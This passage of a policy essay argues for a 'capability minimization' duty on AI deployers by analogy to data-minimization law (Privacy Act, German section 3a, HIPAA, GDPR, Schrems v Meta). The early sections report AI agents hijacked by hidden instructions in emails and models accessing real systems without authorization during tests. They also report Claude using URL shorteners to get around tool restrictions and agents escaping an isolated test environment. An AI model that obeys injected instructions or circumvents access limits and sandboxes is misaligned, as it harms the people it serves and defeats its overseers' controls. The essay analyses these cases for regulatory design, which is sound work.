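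where nᵢ(s) is the expected number of incidents of type i per year and dᵢ(s) is the average damage from each. Suppose the city office compares two language models, both of which read and answer its 100,000 emails without review. A wrong reply costs €20 to put right. Attackers send 100 emails with hidden instructions, and the weaker model follows more of them. All these numbers are invented.

| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
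|---|---|---|
| Wrong replies per year | 2,000 | 500 |
| Cost of wrong replies | €40,000 | €10,000 |
| Hijackings per year | 20 | 3 |
| Damage per hijacking if the model can only send replies | €500 | €2,000 |
| **Expected harm if it can only send replies** | **€50,000** | **€16,000** |
| Damage per hijacking if it can also reach the city's network | €500 | €100,000 |
| **Expected harm if it can also reach the network** | **€50,000** | **€310,000** |

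If the models can only send replies, the weaker one does about three times as much harm as the stronger one. Each hijacking of the stronger model costs more, but that model makes far fewer mistakes. With access to the network, the stronger model does about six times as much harm as the weaker one, even though it still makes fewer mistakes and is hijacked less often. The weaker model's damage stays at €500 because the example assumes that it lacks the skill to exploit the network.

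The models break even when each hijacking of the stronger one costs about €13,300, since

€10,000 + 3 × €13,333 ≈ €50,000

The office would therefore have to estimate how bad a rare event could be, possibly without ever having seen one. Each year until the first serious hijacking, its record of ordinary errors would make the stronger model look like the better choice.

A collection of public complaints about AI agents illustrates how much the rare cases can matter. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* classifies 3,607 reports and rates 1,373 of them as minor and 121 as severe, meaning irreversible or critical harm. If a severe incident does more than about 11 times the damage of a minor one, the severe incidents do more total damage than the minor ones. The reports are unverified, an AI model assigned the ratings, and people may be more likely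 to post about dramatic failures, so the true share of severe incidents could be quite different.

### Keeping the strong model and limiting its access

In the example, the stronger model without network access has the lowest figure in the table, €16,000. This suggests that, instead of minimizing capability, an office could keep the stronger model for its reliability and use least privilege to limit the damage. Anthropic responded to the false police tip this way, turning off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behavior.

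This works only if the limit is in place. In July 2026, Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* reported that several Anthropic models, including Mythos 5, had accessed real systems without authorization during cybersecurity tests. A misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, so the people running the test believed there was a limit when there was none. Anthropic considers such behavior unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells Claude to carry out a cyberattack. But a city office can misconfigure a permission as easily as a testing company can, and an attacker could put the instruction in an email.

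Capable models may also find ways around limits. Claude used URL shortening services to get around restrictions in its web-fetching tool. Faisal recounts a far more serious case in July, when OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test escaped from an isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, however, reports that a review of recent evaluations found no case in which a model broke out of the company's own isolation software to reach outside resources. The review did find that models had made use of configuration errors, though without compromising outside systems.

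Access limits weaken the case for giving up a strong model but do not remove it, because they protect best when the task needs little access. An agent that manages the city's network needs access to that network, so a less capable model could limit the damage in a way that permissions can't.

### Two duties that can choose different systems

A duty to minimize capability can therefore lead to a different purchase than a duty to minimize risk. If both models in the example are adequate and can only send replies, minimizing capability requires the weaker one, with an expected harm of €50,000, while minimizing risk requires the stronger one, with an expected harm of €16,000. If the model must have network access, both duties require the weaker one.

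A legislature could reduce the conflict by making safety part of adequacy:

minimize C(s), subject to: Q(s, T) ≥ q₀ and H(s) ≤ h₀

where h₀ is the highest expected harm that the law allows. If h₀ were €20,000, the office would have to use the stronger model for replies, because the weaker one would no longer count as adequate. Neither model could have network access, since both would exceed the limit.

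But this version requires an estimate of H(s), including harm from events that may never have happened. Data minimization spares controllers most of that work, because they can delete an unnecessary field without calculating the probability of a leak. Capability minimization would do the same for deployers only where less capability reliably means less harm. The evidence for this is strongest for systems with broad access and for replacing a language model with software that cannot follow instructions, and much weaker for replacing one language model with another.

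## Minimum-data duties before the GDPR

Long before the GDPR, lawmakers in the United States and Germany told organizations to manage with less personal data. The US Privacy Act of 1974 limited what federal agencies could keep. Germany's section 3a, in force from 2001, governed the choice and design of computer systems, which makes it the closest legal precedent for capability minimization. The US health privacy rule, usually called HIPAA after the statute behind it, has bound most hospitals, doctors and health insurers since 2003. The results varied widely, depending mainly on who defined the purpose and what happened to organizations that ignored the rule.

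### The Privacy Act and "relevant and necessary"

Hoofnagle and colleagues note that in the 1970s the United States seriously applied its new privacy principles only to the federal government and credit reporting. Under the Privacy Act, an agency may keep information about a person only if it is "relevant and necessary" to a purpose that a statute or an executive order requires the agency to accomplish. The GDPR lets a company choose its own purpose, so the Act looks stricter. But Congress often describes an agency's work broadly, and the President, who heads the agencies the Act restrains, can add purposes by executive order.

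Courts have read the provision loosely. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Overview of the Privacy Act of 1974*, an agency complies as long as the information it keeps is relevant and necessary to one of its legal purposes. In *Jones v. Treasury* (1983), a court allowed the Treasury to keep a record of an unsubstantiated allegation that one of its agents had committed a crime. In *Thompson v. State* (2005), a court allowed the State Department to keep information about an employee's personal relationship because it was related to allegations that her supervisor had shown favoritism. Another court held in 1998 that the provision requires the type of information to be relevant to the agency's mission, but doesn't require the information to be accurate.

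The overview cites 13 decisions on this provision and reports no violation in any of them. The Department defends agencies in court, so its selection may favor them, but the same overview reports agency losses under neighboring provisions. One requires agencies to collect information directly from the person concerned, as far as practicable, when the information could count against that person. In *Waters v. Thornburgh* (1989), a supervisor at the Justice Department suspected an employee of misusing leave and asked a state board whether the employee had taken the bar exam. The appeals court found a violation because the supervisor should have asked the employee first.

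Some of the difference is probably because a judge can easily establish whom the supervisor asked first, while ruling that a record is unnecessary means telling an agency what it needs for its own work.

A court that read capability minimization this way would ask whether the city office's frontier agent is germane to answering mail. It is, so the office would win without having to compare it with the mid-sized model. To avoid this, a statute would have to require the comparison explicitly.

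### Routine uses

The Privacy Act also restricts what an agency may do with the records it holds. An agency generally needs a person's written consent to disclose their record. One exception is for a "routine use", which the Act defines as a use compatible with the purpose for which the agency collected the record. Each agency writes and publishes its own list of routine uses. *The Privacy Act of 1974*, by the American privacy advocacy group EPIC, reports that agencies have exploited this exception to get around the limits on sharing.

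An agency that wants to share its benefit records with a new recipient can add that recipient to the list. The requirement that the sharing be "compatible" is meant to limit this, but the agency itself first decides what is compatible, and someone has to sue to challenge that decision.

Courts have sometimes enforced the notice requirement. The form on which an agency collects information must state the routine uses. In *Covert v. Harrington* (1989), an appeals court held that an agency could not later invoke a routine use if it had not given this notice. The White House budget office had said in its 1975 guidelines that a missing notice should not prevent an agency from using the information.

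Even a successful argument about notice may achieve little. The Social Security Administration gave the Department of Transportation records showing that a pilot named Cooper had HIV. In *Cooper v. FAA* (2008), a federal court in California held the disclosure improper because the notice on his form was insufficient. But the Act compensates only "actual damages", and in 2012 the Supreme Court ruled that these do not include emotional distress. Cooper had not claimed a financial loss, so he recovered nothing. No independent authority can fine an agency under the Act, so enforcement is left largely to individuals like Cooper.

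The exemptions are also wide. EPIC notes that law enforcement agencies can exempt themselves from the Act's rules. *Privacy Act*, a guide from ACUS, the federal body that studies administrative procedure, explains that the Act focuses on "systems of records", groups of records that can be retrieved by a name or another personal identifier. A file of complaints that staff search only by date could therefore fall outside the Act, even if it is full of names.

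Official reviewers have criticized the Act on these grounds for decades. The Privacy Protection Study Commission, which the Act created, concluded in 1977 that the law had benefited the public less than its supporters expected. In 2003 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, found uneven compliance across agencies. In 2008 it reported that the "system of records" definition left out much of the government's handling of personal data, and that agencies did not have to describe their purposes specifically.

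These weaknesses matter more when a government wants to combine its databases. In March 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to give designated officials access to all unclassified records, as far as the law allowed, to find waste and fraud. A federal judge stopped the Department of Government Efficiency, a team set up to cut spending, from seeing most Social Security records because the government had not shown why the team needed so much. In June 2025 the Supreme Court lifted that restriction while the case continued. The dispute concerned another exception, for officials who need a record to do their jobs, but it raised the same difficulty, because a mandate to look for fraud anywhere can make almost any record seem necessary.

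An AI duty with a similar exception would let a deployer add tasks to its published list. The city office could buy a model to sort mail, then later add "drafting replies" and "checking benefit claims" without having to consider whether a less capable system could do the new work. A legislature could prevent this by requiring deployers to compare systems again whenever they change the list.

### Germany's rule on choosing systems

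Section 3a of the *Bundesdatenschutzgesetz* (2006), Germany's Federal Data Protection Act as it stood that year, was headed "data avoidance and data economy" and applied to companies as well as public bodies. It required them to design and select data processing systems with the aim of using no personal data, or as little as possible. They also had to anonymize data, or replace names with pseudonyms, where this was possible and the effort was proportionate to the protection gained.

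This goes further than asking whether an existing system needs each piece of data. *Datensparsamkeit oder Datenreichtum* (Roßnagel, Friedewald and colleagues, 2017), a German policy paper on whether data economy is outdated, gives billing as an example. A telephone company that charges by the minute needs a record of how long each customer talks, so an ordinary necessity test would approve the record. Data economy also asks whether the company could charge a flat rate, which would remove the need to record the minutes for billing.

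A similar question arises for the city office under capability minimization. If the office designs its process around an agent that looks up files and sends replies by itself, only a highly capable model may be adequate, but a smaller model may do if clerks look up the files. A duty modeled on section 3a would cover the choice between these designs, while a duty that took the process as given would not.

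Roßnagel and colleagues describe data economy as a sequence. An organization should do without personal data if it can provide the same function another way. Otherwise, it should design the process to use as little as possible, for example by restricting access, and then delete or anonymize the data as early as it can. In an AI version, the organization could first ask whether it needs AI at all, then choose the least capable adequate system, and withdraw it when the task ends.

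The German rule had hardly any force. The Federal Ministry of Justice and Consumer Protection's *Federal Data Protection Act* (2013), an official translation of the amended law, lists 29 offences that could lead to a fine, and breaching section 3a is not among them. An authority could fine a company up to €50,000 for failing to appoint a data protection official on time and up to €300,000 for collecting non-public personal data without authorization. But the law provided no fine for a company that had a legal basis for its data and chose a system that used far more than an alternative would have.

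An authority could have fined the company indirectly by first ordering it to change its system, since ignoring an enforceable order was an offence with a maximum fine of €50,000. But the order would have been difficult to defend in court, because section 3a required organizations to pursue an aim without specifying how close they had to come to it.

Thoma (2009) describes the legislature's 2009 amendments as largely a reaction to data protection breaches at well-known companies, including the retailer Lidl, Deutsche Telekom and the national railway. The amendments extended section 3a from data processing systems to all collection, processing and use of personal data, but still attached no fine to it.

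*The principle of Datensparsamkeit*, a post from HIIG, a Berlin research institute for internet and society, calls section 3a a *Programmsatz*, a statement of a policy goal. The post opposes applying the principle to big data, which is a reason to play down the rule's force. But Pohle (2014), who supported the principle, also wanted it strengthened. *Kausalitäten, Korrelationen und Datenschutzrecht* argued that the ordinary necessity requirement had become "toothless" against methods that search data for correlations, and called for stronger data avoidance in its place.

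An analyst looking for correlations may not know in advance which data will be useful. A shop that wants to predict late payments could claim that it needs every field it has, because any of them might improve the prediction. A deployer of a general-purpose model can make the same argument about abilities. The city office can't predict everything that residents will write about, so it could say that a letter might one day require legal reasoning, chemistry or Portuguese. Tests on a representative sample of old mail would partly answer this argument, but they wouldn't settle what rare letters might require.

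By 2017, section 3a had been in force for 16 years. Roßnagel and colleagues found that techniques for using less data existed but companies had barely built them into their services. For example, Germany's identity card let customers prove online that they were adults without revealing their date of birth. Political support had also weakened. Roßnagel and colleagues quote Chancellor Angela Merkel, who placed data economy in "the last century", and Vice-Chancellor Sigmar Gabriel, who described minimization as roughly the opposite of the big data business model.

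The lack of a fine does not fully explain this. Roßnagel and colleagues also report that consumers were rarely willing to pay for services that did not use their data, and some of the techniques were hard to use on large datasets. Small fines did not guarantee compliance either. Hoofnagle and colleagues attribute the poor compliance with the EU's 1995 directive to low penalties. In 2017, France's CNIL could fine Facebook only €150,000 for tracking users, the maximum at the time.

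Still, Germany's experience is the best available warning for an AI duty. Germany had a statutory rule about choosing systems, and after 16 years the products the rule favored were still uncommon. A law that only required deployers to "aim for" the least capable system would probably remain a statement of intent too. The comparison is imperfect because small models are often cheaper than large ones, so deployers may already have a reason to choose them.

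### How GDPR Article 25 succeeded section 3a

Bygrave (2017), in *Data Protection by Design and by Default*, identifies section 3a as the national rule that came closest to Article 25 of the GDPR. Article 25(1) requires controllers to take technical and organizational measures to implement principles such as data minimization. The duty applies when a controller chooses the means of processing and during the processing itself, so it covers the purchase of a system. Controllers may take account of cost, the state of the art and the risks to people. Unlike section 3a, the duty is backed by fines of up to €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover.

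Article 25(2) is more definite. By default, a controller may process only the data that each specific purpose requires. An inspector can open a new account on a social network, leave the settings alone, and see whether strangers can read the profile. It is much harder to decide whether a company took "appropriate" measures when it designed the network. Before the GDPR applied, Bygrave predicted that this vagueness would make severe penalties under Article 25(1) difficult to impose. Authorities have since enforced Article 25 often enough for the Future of Privacy Forum's *Unlocking Data Protection By Design & By Default* (2023) to draw lessons from their decisions.

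For AI, the equivalent of a default would be a system that starts with no tools, no network access and no permission to send anything, so the deployer would have to enable each one deliberately. An inspector could check compliance with such a rule without deciding which of two models is more capable.

Bygrave's other main criticism is that Article 25 binds controllers, although other companies often make the important design decisions. The GDPR says only that producers "should be encouraged" to take data protection into account. The drafters apparently hoped that controllers would pass the duty on to their suppliers, but Bygrave doubted that controllers had enough market power to do so and noted that the market for privacy-friendly products was not yet strong.

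Deployers of AI are in a similar position, since a city office cannot make a frontier developer build a model without hacking skills to handle municipal mail. The European Parliament had proposed making data protection by design a condition of public tenders, which would have used governments' combined purchasing power. The final text says only that tenders should take the principles "into consideration". A legislature that wanted less capable systems to exist could adopt a condition like Parliament's for AI tenders, or place part of the duty on providers.

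Article 25 also left some supporters of the German rule dissatisfied. An expert opinion published by vzbv (2019), the federation of German consumer organizations, recommended adding an explicit duty of data avoidance to the GDPR's minimization principle. Such a duty would push controllers to look for ways to work without personal data.

### HIPAA's roles and access lists

The HIPAA Privacy Rule starts with an equally general standard. Covered organizations must make reasonable efforts to limit health information to the "minimum necessary" for the purpose of a use, disclosure or request. But the rule also prescribes a procedure for applying this standard. A hospital must identify which employees, or classes of employees, need health information for their work, which categories they need, and under what conditions. It must then make reasonable efforts to limit their access accordingly.

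For example, a billing clerk might see treatment dates and insurance details but not a psychiatrist's notes. The hospital needs standard procedures that limit what it sends in routine disclosures, such as claims to an insurer, and it must review unusual disclosures individually. It may not use or hand over a complete medical record unless it can specifically justify needing all of it.

HIPAA's main exemption covers disclosures to, and requests by, health care providers for treatment. If a surgeon asks another hospital for a patient's history, neither side has to work out the minimum, because leaving out an allergy could kill the patient. Disclosures to the patient, authorized by the patient or required by law are also exempt. An AI statute could make a similar exception for tasks where using a slightly weaker system could cost lives, such as reading scans for tumors. That exception would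 remove the duty from some of the most sensitive uses of AI, as HIPAA's does for some of the most sensitive data.

HIPAA also lets an organization rely, where reasonable, on statements by certain requesters, including public officials and other covered organizations, that they are asking for the minimum. This saves time, but a similar provision for AI would be risky if it let deployers rely on a provider's assurance that they need its larger model, because the provider would profit from giving that assurance.

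Patients cannot sue under HIPAA. They can complain to the Office for Civil Rights in the Department of Health and Human Services, which can investigate and impose penalties. State attorneys general can also bring cases. Using or disclosing more than the minimum necessary is one of the five most common issues in complaints to the office. This indicates that people can recognize a breach, but not how many go unnoticed.

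The US Office for Civil Rights investigated a hospital in Yakima, Washington, after 23 security guards in the emergency department used their logins to look at the records of 419 people without a job-related reason. In 2023 the hospital agreed to pay $240,000 and to improve its procedures. The office could apply the limit on access by comparing what the guards had opened with what their job required, without deciding in general how much information a hospital needs.

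This comparison requires a record of access. Bygrave recounts *I v Finland* (2008), in which a woman with HIV suspected that people had read her hospital file without permission. The hospital's system did not keep a full log of who had consulted her file, so she could not prove this in the Finnish courts. The European Court of Human Rights held that Finland had violated her right to private life. It found that a legal right to compensation was not enough, because she needed "practical and effective protection" against unauthorized access in the first place.

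An AI agent can produce both kinds of evidence. Let A be the set of actions that the deployer has approved for a role, and L the set of actions that appear in the agent's log. An inspector can then look at two differences:

L ∖ A = actions the agent took without approval

A ∖ L = approved actions the agent never took

Suppose the city office approves reading incoming mail, saving drafts and opening residents' files, and a year's log shows that the agent read mail, saved drafts and sent 40 replies. The office had not approved sending replies, so it has broken its own rule. The agent never opened residents' files, so the office should probably withdraw that permission. It might keep an unused permission for emergencies, but it would have to explain why.

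This method checks access and autonomy but does little to check the general ability of the model behind the agent. The office could replace its mid-sized model with a frontier model without changing either set. To cover that choice, the list would also have to name the models approved for each role.

### Comparing the duties

| | Privacy Act | Section 3a | HIPAA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who defines the purpose | Congress or the President, though agencies write their own routine uses | The organization, within the law | The organization, within the uses the rule permits |
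| Who can act on a breach | The person affected, by suing | An authority, at most by ordering a change | A federal office and state attorneys general |
| Fine for the organization | No | Only for disobeying an order | Yes |
| Main exemptions | Law enforcement; records not retrieved by name or identifier | None in the section, but anonymization only where the effort is reasonable | Disclosures for treatment, to the patient or required by law |
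| What an inspector can check | Published notices and forms | Little that is definite | Role lists and access records |

HIPAA defines the minimum as vaguely as the others do, so its advantage comes from making each organization write down its own minimum in a form that an outsider can compare with what happened. An organization can still set that minimum too generously. If a hospital's list gave every employee access to every record, its logs would always match the list, so the authority must also be able to challenge the list itself.

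For the city office, such a list might allow the mail system to use a mid-sized model, read incoming letters and save drafts, with a named official responsible for any change. An inspector could compare the list with the purchase records, permissions and logs. Testing would still be needed to determine whether the mid-sized model was the right choice, but to adopt a frontier agent, the office would have to either change the list and defend the change or visibly break its own rule.

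## Purpose: who decides what the system is for

A written list of approved tasks restrains an office only if the tasks are narrow. The organization that has to comply with data protection law usually describes its own purpose, and the deployer would probably do the same under capability minimization.

A short argument shows why a wider purpose can only raise the minimum. Let P be a list of tasks, and let A(P) be the available systems that are good enough at every task on it:

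A(P) = all systems s in S with Q(s, t) ≥ qₜ for every task t in P

where qₜ is the adequacy threshold for task t. If the office adds tasks and gets a longer list P′, any system that is adequate for P′ is also adequate for P, but some systems that were adequate for P may now fail. So, as long as at least one system can do everything on the longer list,

lowest C(s) in A(P′) ≥ lowest C(s) in A(P)

Adding a task never forces the office to use a weaker system, and it may allow a stronger one. Likewise, under data minimization, a shop that adds "predicting late payments" to "delivering orders" can keep all the data it needed for deliveries, plus any extra data needed for the prediction.

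The effect grows quickly with the number of tasks. Suppose a small model is good enough at 95% of the tasks an office might list, and its success at each task is independent of its success at the others. The chance that it is good enough at all n tasks is 0.95ⁿ, which is 36% for 20 tasks and 0.6% for 100. Real tasks overlap, so the chance would fall more slowly, but a long list is still likely to contain something that only the strongest models do well.

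### What "specified" and "explicit" require

The GDPR tries to prevent this by requiring purposes to be specified and explicit. Both words come from the 1995 directive, and Europe's data protection authorities jointly explained their interpretation in 2013. By their interpretation, a purpose is specified if it is detailed enough to show which processing it does and does not cover. Improving users' experience, "marketing purposes", "IT-security purposes" and "future research" usually fail this test unless the organization adds detail.

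The level of detail the authorities expect depends on the setting. A boutique that mails a paper catalogue to its 200 customers once a year only has to tell them so. A retailer that sells across Europe and analyzes purchases to personalize its offers has to explain much more, including the criteria it uses to profile customers. Longer notices are not always better, because a legalistic notice may consist mostly of disclaimers.

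To make a purpose explicit, an organization has to word it so that its own staff, the authorities and the people concerned all understand it in the same way. If the organization describes its purpose badly or falsely, it is still not free to do as it likes, and the authorities would work out the real purpose from the facts, including what people could reasonably have expected.

Related operations can share one overall purpose. For example, processing a benefit claim includes checking the claimant's identity, applying the eligibility rules and consulting other agencies' records. But an organization cannot use one broad purpose to cover remotely connected activities, and data necessary for one purpose are not automatically necessary for another.

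This reading is demanding, but it is guidance, and the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) makes the final decision on what the law means. Practice under the directive was also looser. The authorities themselves noted that some countries let organizations define their purposes very broadly.

If an AI statute used the same test, a stated purpose of "general staff assistant" would fail, because nobody could tell from it whether the assistant may summarize a resident's medical file or assess a job applicant. "Drafting replies to residents' emails for a clerk to check" would pass.

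### Reusing data for another purpose

Organizations often find new uses for data they already hold. The GDPR allows this if the person consents, if a suitable law provides for it, or if the new purpose is compatible with the old one. Article 6(4) lists five factors for judging compatibility:

- the link between the two purposes
- the context in which the organization collected the data, especially its relationship with the people concerned
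- the nature of the data, such as whether they concern health
- the possible consequences for those people
- safeguards such as encryption

In one of the authorities' examples, a bus company makes its drivers blow into a breathalyzer before each shift. The device records the time of each test, and the company secretly uses these times to check whether drivers arrive punctually. The authorities regarded this use as probably incompatible with the test's original purpose, because drivers would not expect an alcohol check to monitor their punctuality, could face discipline, and had no choice about taking the test.

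The CJEU's *Digi Távközlési és Szolgáltató Kft. v Nemzeti Adatvédelmi és Információszabadság Hatóság* (2022) shows how a compatible use can still become unlawful. After a server failure in April 2018, Digi, a Hungarian internet and television provider, copied the data of about a third of its private customers into a test database to find and correct the errors. It should have deleted the database once it had fixed the fault, but kept it for nearly 18 months. In September 2019 an ethical hacker gained access to data on about 322,000 people and reported it to the company. The Hungarian data protection authority fined Digi about €248,000.

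Digi argued that the copy served the same purpose as the original, because it kept customers' data accessible during the repair. The authority said the copy had a different purpose, testing and error correction. The CJEU used the authority's description but found a specific link between the two purposes, since errors in the database could disrupt the service that customers had paid for. Customers could also expect such repairs. Copying the data was therefore compatible with the original purpose, subject to the Hungarian court's check of the facts. But the GDPR does not allow a company to keep such a copy for longer than the tests and corrections require, and the Court considered it irrelevant that Digi had forgotten to delete the database.

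A compatibility test for AI would let a deployer extend a system to closely related tasks. The city office could probably use its mail model to translate a letter before sorting it, but not to decide whether the sender should receive housing benefit, because that decision has much more serious consequences for the resident. The test would not be enough by itself, because a new use can be compatible with the old one even when a less capable system could do the new task. For example, translating letters with the mail model is compatible with sorting them, but a simple translation program might be adequate.

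The rule on deletion carries over more directly. If the office gives an agent access to all its files to repair a damaged archive, it should withdraw that access once the archive works again, because the purpose has ended.

### *Schrems v Meta*: the company's contract as the purpose

The courts' longest examination of a purpose a company wrote for itself began in 2014, when the Austrian privacy campaigner Max Schrems sued Facebook's Irish company, now Meta Platforms Ireland, in Vienna. Among other things, he wanted it to stop using his data for personalized advertising.

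Under Article 6 of the GDPR, an organization needs a legal basis for everything it does with personal data. Two such bases are the person's consent and the need to process the data to perform a contract with that person. Facebook relied mainly on the contract. Its terms of use described a personalized service that included personalized advertising, so it argued that it needed the data to deliver the service it had promised.

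The Vienna trial court accepted this in June 2020. It acknowledged that Facebook itself had set the purpose of the contract, but found that Schrems had agreed to the terms and could end the contract by deleting his account. Until he did, Facebook could continue using his data. In December the Vienna Higher Regional Court (2020) upheld the decision. It reasoned that users let Facebook use all the personal data available to it instead of paying money, and that this exchange was neither immoral nor unusual. Because the use of data was central to the contract, the court also considered it "necessary" for the contract.

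On this reasoning, a company can make any processing necessary by promising it in the terms of use. The law firm CMS would have welcomed more business-friendly rulings on data protection, but it thought the appeal court had probably gone too far and warned companies not to rely on their contracts to expand advertising at will.

The Austrian Supreme Court awarded Schrems €500 in damages in June 2021 and sent four questions to the CJEU. Euronews (2021) reported that one was whether Facebook could undermine the stronger protection of consent merely by declaring that it intended to process the data. Another concerned minimization and the data Facebook collects through "Like" buttons and other online sources.

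The CJEU answered the question about contracts in July 2023, in a different case between Meta and Germany's competition authority. Processing is necessary for a contract only if it is objectively indispensable to a purpose that forms an essential part of the service for the user. The company must show that it could not provide the main service without the processing. A mention in the contract is not enough, nor is usefulness, and there must be no workable, less intrusive alternative. If a contract bundles several services that the company could provide separately, the test applies to each.

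The Austrian court then withdrew two of its questions, leaving the one about minimization and one about sensitive data. In *Maximilian Schrems v Meta Platforms Ireland Ltd*, decided on October 4, 2024, the CJEU held that a social network may not use all the personal data it has obtained for targeted advertising without limiting how long it uses the data or which types it includes. The ruling covers data from users and third parties, whether collected on the platform or elsewhere.

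The Court therefore applied minimization even though the purpose was targeted advertising. A possible benefit does not make every piece of data necessary forever, even if Facebook could have argued that any old post might slightly improve its choice of advertisements. noyb's *CJEU* (2024), a statement from the privacy organization that Schrems founded, adds that the limit applies even to users who consent to personalized advertising. Schrems's lawyer predicted that Meta could use only a small part of its data for advertising from then on.

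The ruling prohibits an extreme case but doesn't set a limit on how much data a network may use. A network that deleted data after ten years and excluded one category would no longer fit the Court's description, but it might still use far more data than it needs. heise online's *ECJ* reports that the CJEU left the final judgment in the case to the Austrian court.

### What decided the case

The Austrian Supreme Court gave its final ruling on November 26, 2025. Schrems won most of what mattered to him, but none of it on data minimization grounds.

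| What Schrems asked for | Result | Deciding reason |
|---|---|---|
| An end to the use of his data for personalized advertising | Won | Meta had no legal basis |
| An end to the use of data from his visits to other websites without his consent | Won, except for technical data needed to display a page | The data included sensitive data, and no exception applied |
| An end to the use of data from third parties for Meta's own purposes | Lost | The request was too vague |
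| Full information about his data, including purposes, recipients and origin | Won | The right of access |

The court held that Meta's contract with Schrems did not make it necessary to process his data for personalized advertising. Meta personalizes advertisements as a service to advertisers, who pay for it. This finances the social network but is not the service that the network provides to its users. Meta's commercial interest was not a sufficient legal basis either, because users of a free network need not expect this use of their data without their consent. Meta had the burden of proof and offered no other basis, so the court found the processing unlawful. It therefore did not have to decide whether Meta had collected far more data than it needed, as Schrems had also argued.

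The result on other websites also depended on the GDPR's stricter protection of data about health, politics and sexual orientation, which has no exception for processing that is necessary for a contract. Facebook's plugins appeared on the sites of political parties, on medical sites and on sites for gay people, and Meta collected data from Schrems's visits without separating the sensitive data from the rest. The court therefore treated the whole operation as unlawful. Schrems had spoken publicly about his sexual orientation, but this did not entitle Meta to record his visits to dating platforms.

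He lost on data from third parties because his wording was too broad. Meta's "own purposes" could mean many things, and the court would have had to interpret the contract separately for each kind of processing. It refused to leave those disputes to whoever enforced the order. So even the person the rule protects may lose if nobody has defined the purposes precisely.

The CJEU's answer on minimization still guides courts in other cases, but the Austrian result in *Schrems* would probably have been the same without it. This weakens the case as evidence that a minimization duty can restrain a powerful company. The GDPR limits the purposes for which an organization may use personal data, as well as how much data it may use. A statute that only required the least capable adequate system would have no equivalent of the first limit, which largely decided the Austrian case. A company could choose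 an objectionable purpose and still comply by using the least capable model adequate for it.

noyb's *Austrian Supreme Court* (2025) reports that the case took 11 years and required three rulings by the Austrian Supreme Court and two by the CJEU, with more than €200,000 in legal costs for a financial claim of €500. In November 2023 Facebook began offering users a choice between a paid subscription and consent to personalized advertising. The Austrian court did not assess this arrangement because it came after the trial hearing.

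AI products change faster than that. The trial court ruled the same month OpenAI released GPT-3, an early large language model. By the final ruling, a decision about whether a deployer had needed GPT-3 would have had little practical value. An authority would need the power to order a change while the system is still in use.

### Models without an intended purpose

AI law already depends heavily on purpose. *General Purpose AI Systems in the AI Act* (Boine and Rolnick, 2023) explains that the European Union's AI Act took this approach from product safety law. A manufacturer of synthetic fabric for construction has to meet one standard if the fabric is for roads and another if it is for dams. Whether a product is good enough also depends on its purpose. A French court canceled the sale of a pony that was two centimeters taller than advertised because the buyer wanted it for competitions with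 a height limit, though the same pony would have been adequate for most other buyers.

In the drafts of the AI Act that Boine and Rolnick examined, a system's intended purpose is the use that the provider describes in its instructions, sales material and technical documents. This purpose influences whether the system counts as high-risk and how accurate it must be. Testing need not go beyond what the purpose requires. Boine and Rolnick compare this limit on testing to data minimization, but it reduces providers' work instead of protecting the public.

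The approach suits a program that ranks job applications, but not a general-purpose model. GPT-3 had no intended purpose when it appeared in June 2020, ten months before the European Commission proposed the Act. Lawmakers added rules for such models only after ChatGPT became widely available in late 2022. Boine and Rolnick argue that these additions fit poorly, because the rest of the text assumed every system had a definite use.

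Capability minimization avoids part of this problem because the duty falls on the deployer, which knows the task. The problem returns if the office describes its purpose as broadly as the provider describes the product. If a provider sells a "general assistant" and the office writes "general staff assistant" as its purpose, the model will fit that purpose.

Boine and Rolnick also reject the assumption that an AI system's potential for harm depends only on whether someone uses it in a sensitive setting. A model used only to draft letters about parking permits has a harmless purpose, but it keeps any hacking ability it came with. If Boine and Rolnick are right, an authority could not judge a system's danger from the deployer's description of its task alone, however precise. This supports looking at capability as well as purpose.

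### Three purposes for the same office

The city office's choice between three systems shows how much the wording matters. In its earlier test, all three were good enough at sorting, but only the mid-sized model and the frontier agent were good enough at drafting. For the broadest purpose, suppose the office tests 20 staff tasks of its own choice, from summarizing council papers to analyzing planning appeals, and the mid-sized model is good enough at 17 and the frontier agent at all 20.

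| Stated purpose | Adequate systems | System the duty requires |
|---|---|---|
| Send each incoming email to the right department | All three | Classifier |
| Send each incoming email to the right department and draft a reply for a clerk to check | Mid-sized model, frontier agent | Mid-sized model |
| General staff assistant | Frontier agent | Frontier agent |

The mail, the clerks and the products are the same in every row. Under the last wording, the office can use a frontier agent for all its work because of three tasks out of 20, and it chose those tasks itself. An inspector can't tell from the wording which tasks belong in the test, so if the mid-sized model passed all 20, the office could add one that the model fails.

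The second wording also limits the system's autonomy, because it says that a clerk checks each draft. An inspector can verify this from the log of sent messages. But a precise purpose can still demand a lot of capability. The office could have written "answer residents' emails without staff", which sounds just as specific and might leave the frontier agent as the only adequate system.

### Could authorities reject a purpose?

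The privacy cases show that courts need not accept a regulated party's own description of its purpose. In *Digi*, the CJEU assessed the test database by what the company had done with it. In *Schrems*, the Austrian Supreme Court looked beyond the terms of use to the service users actually receive. A court could likewise ask what staff do with a "general staff assistant."

AI systems often leave good evidence of what they are used for. Suppose the city's frontier agent handled 40,000 requests in a year, and only 20 of them concerned planning appeals, the hardest task on the list. An authority could conclude that the agent's real purpose was routine correspondence. It could then require the city to use the mid-sized model for that work and make a separate arrangement for the appeals.

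The comparison with *Schrems* is weaker for a system that serves only the office's own staff. The court could separate Meta's interest from the service because the contract had another party, the user, who had joined a social network and not an advertising program. The mail system also has an outside party, the residents who expect a correct reply. If the office said it needed the agent to save on salaries, a court might regard this as a way of financing the service and not as part of it. But an assistant that only helps staff with internal work has no outside party. The office decides what work its staff should do, and a court would have little reason to replace the office's view with its own. This is an inference from the reasoning in a data protection case, and a statute could state whose needs count.

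### Stating purposes task by task

A regulator could avoid many of these disputes by requiring deployers to list each task and choose a system for it separately. The CJEU's treatment of bundled services supports this approach, since a company cannot use the needs of one service to justify taking data for another. In the example with 20 tasks, the office could then use the frontier agent for only three.

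The cost depends on the number of tasks. If the city's staff use one assistant for 300 tasks, and it takes ten hours to describe each task, collect examples and grade the results, the office would need

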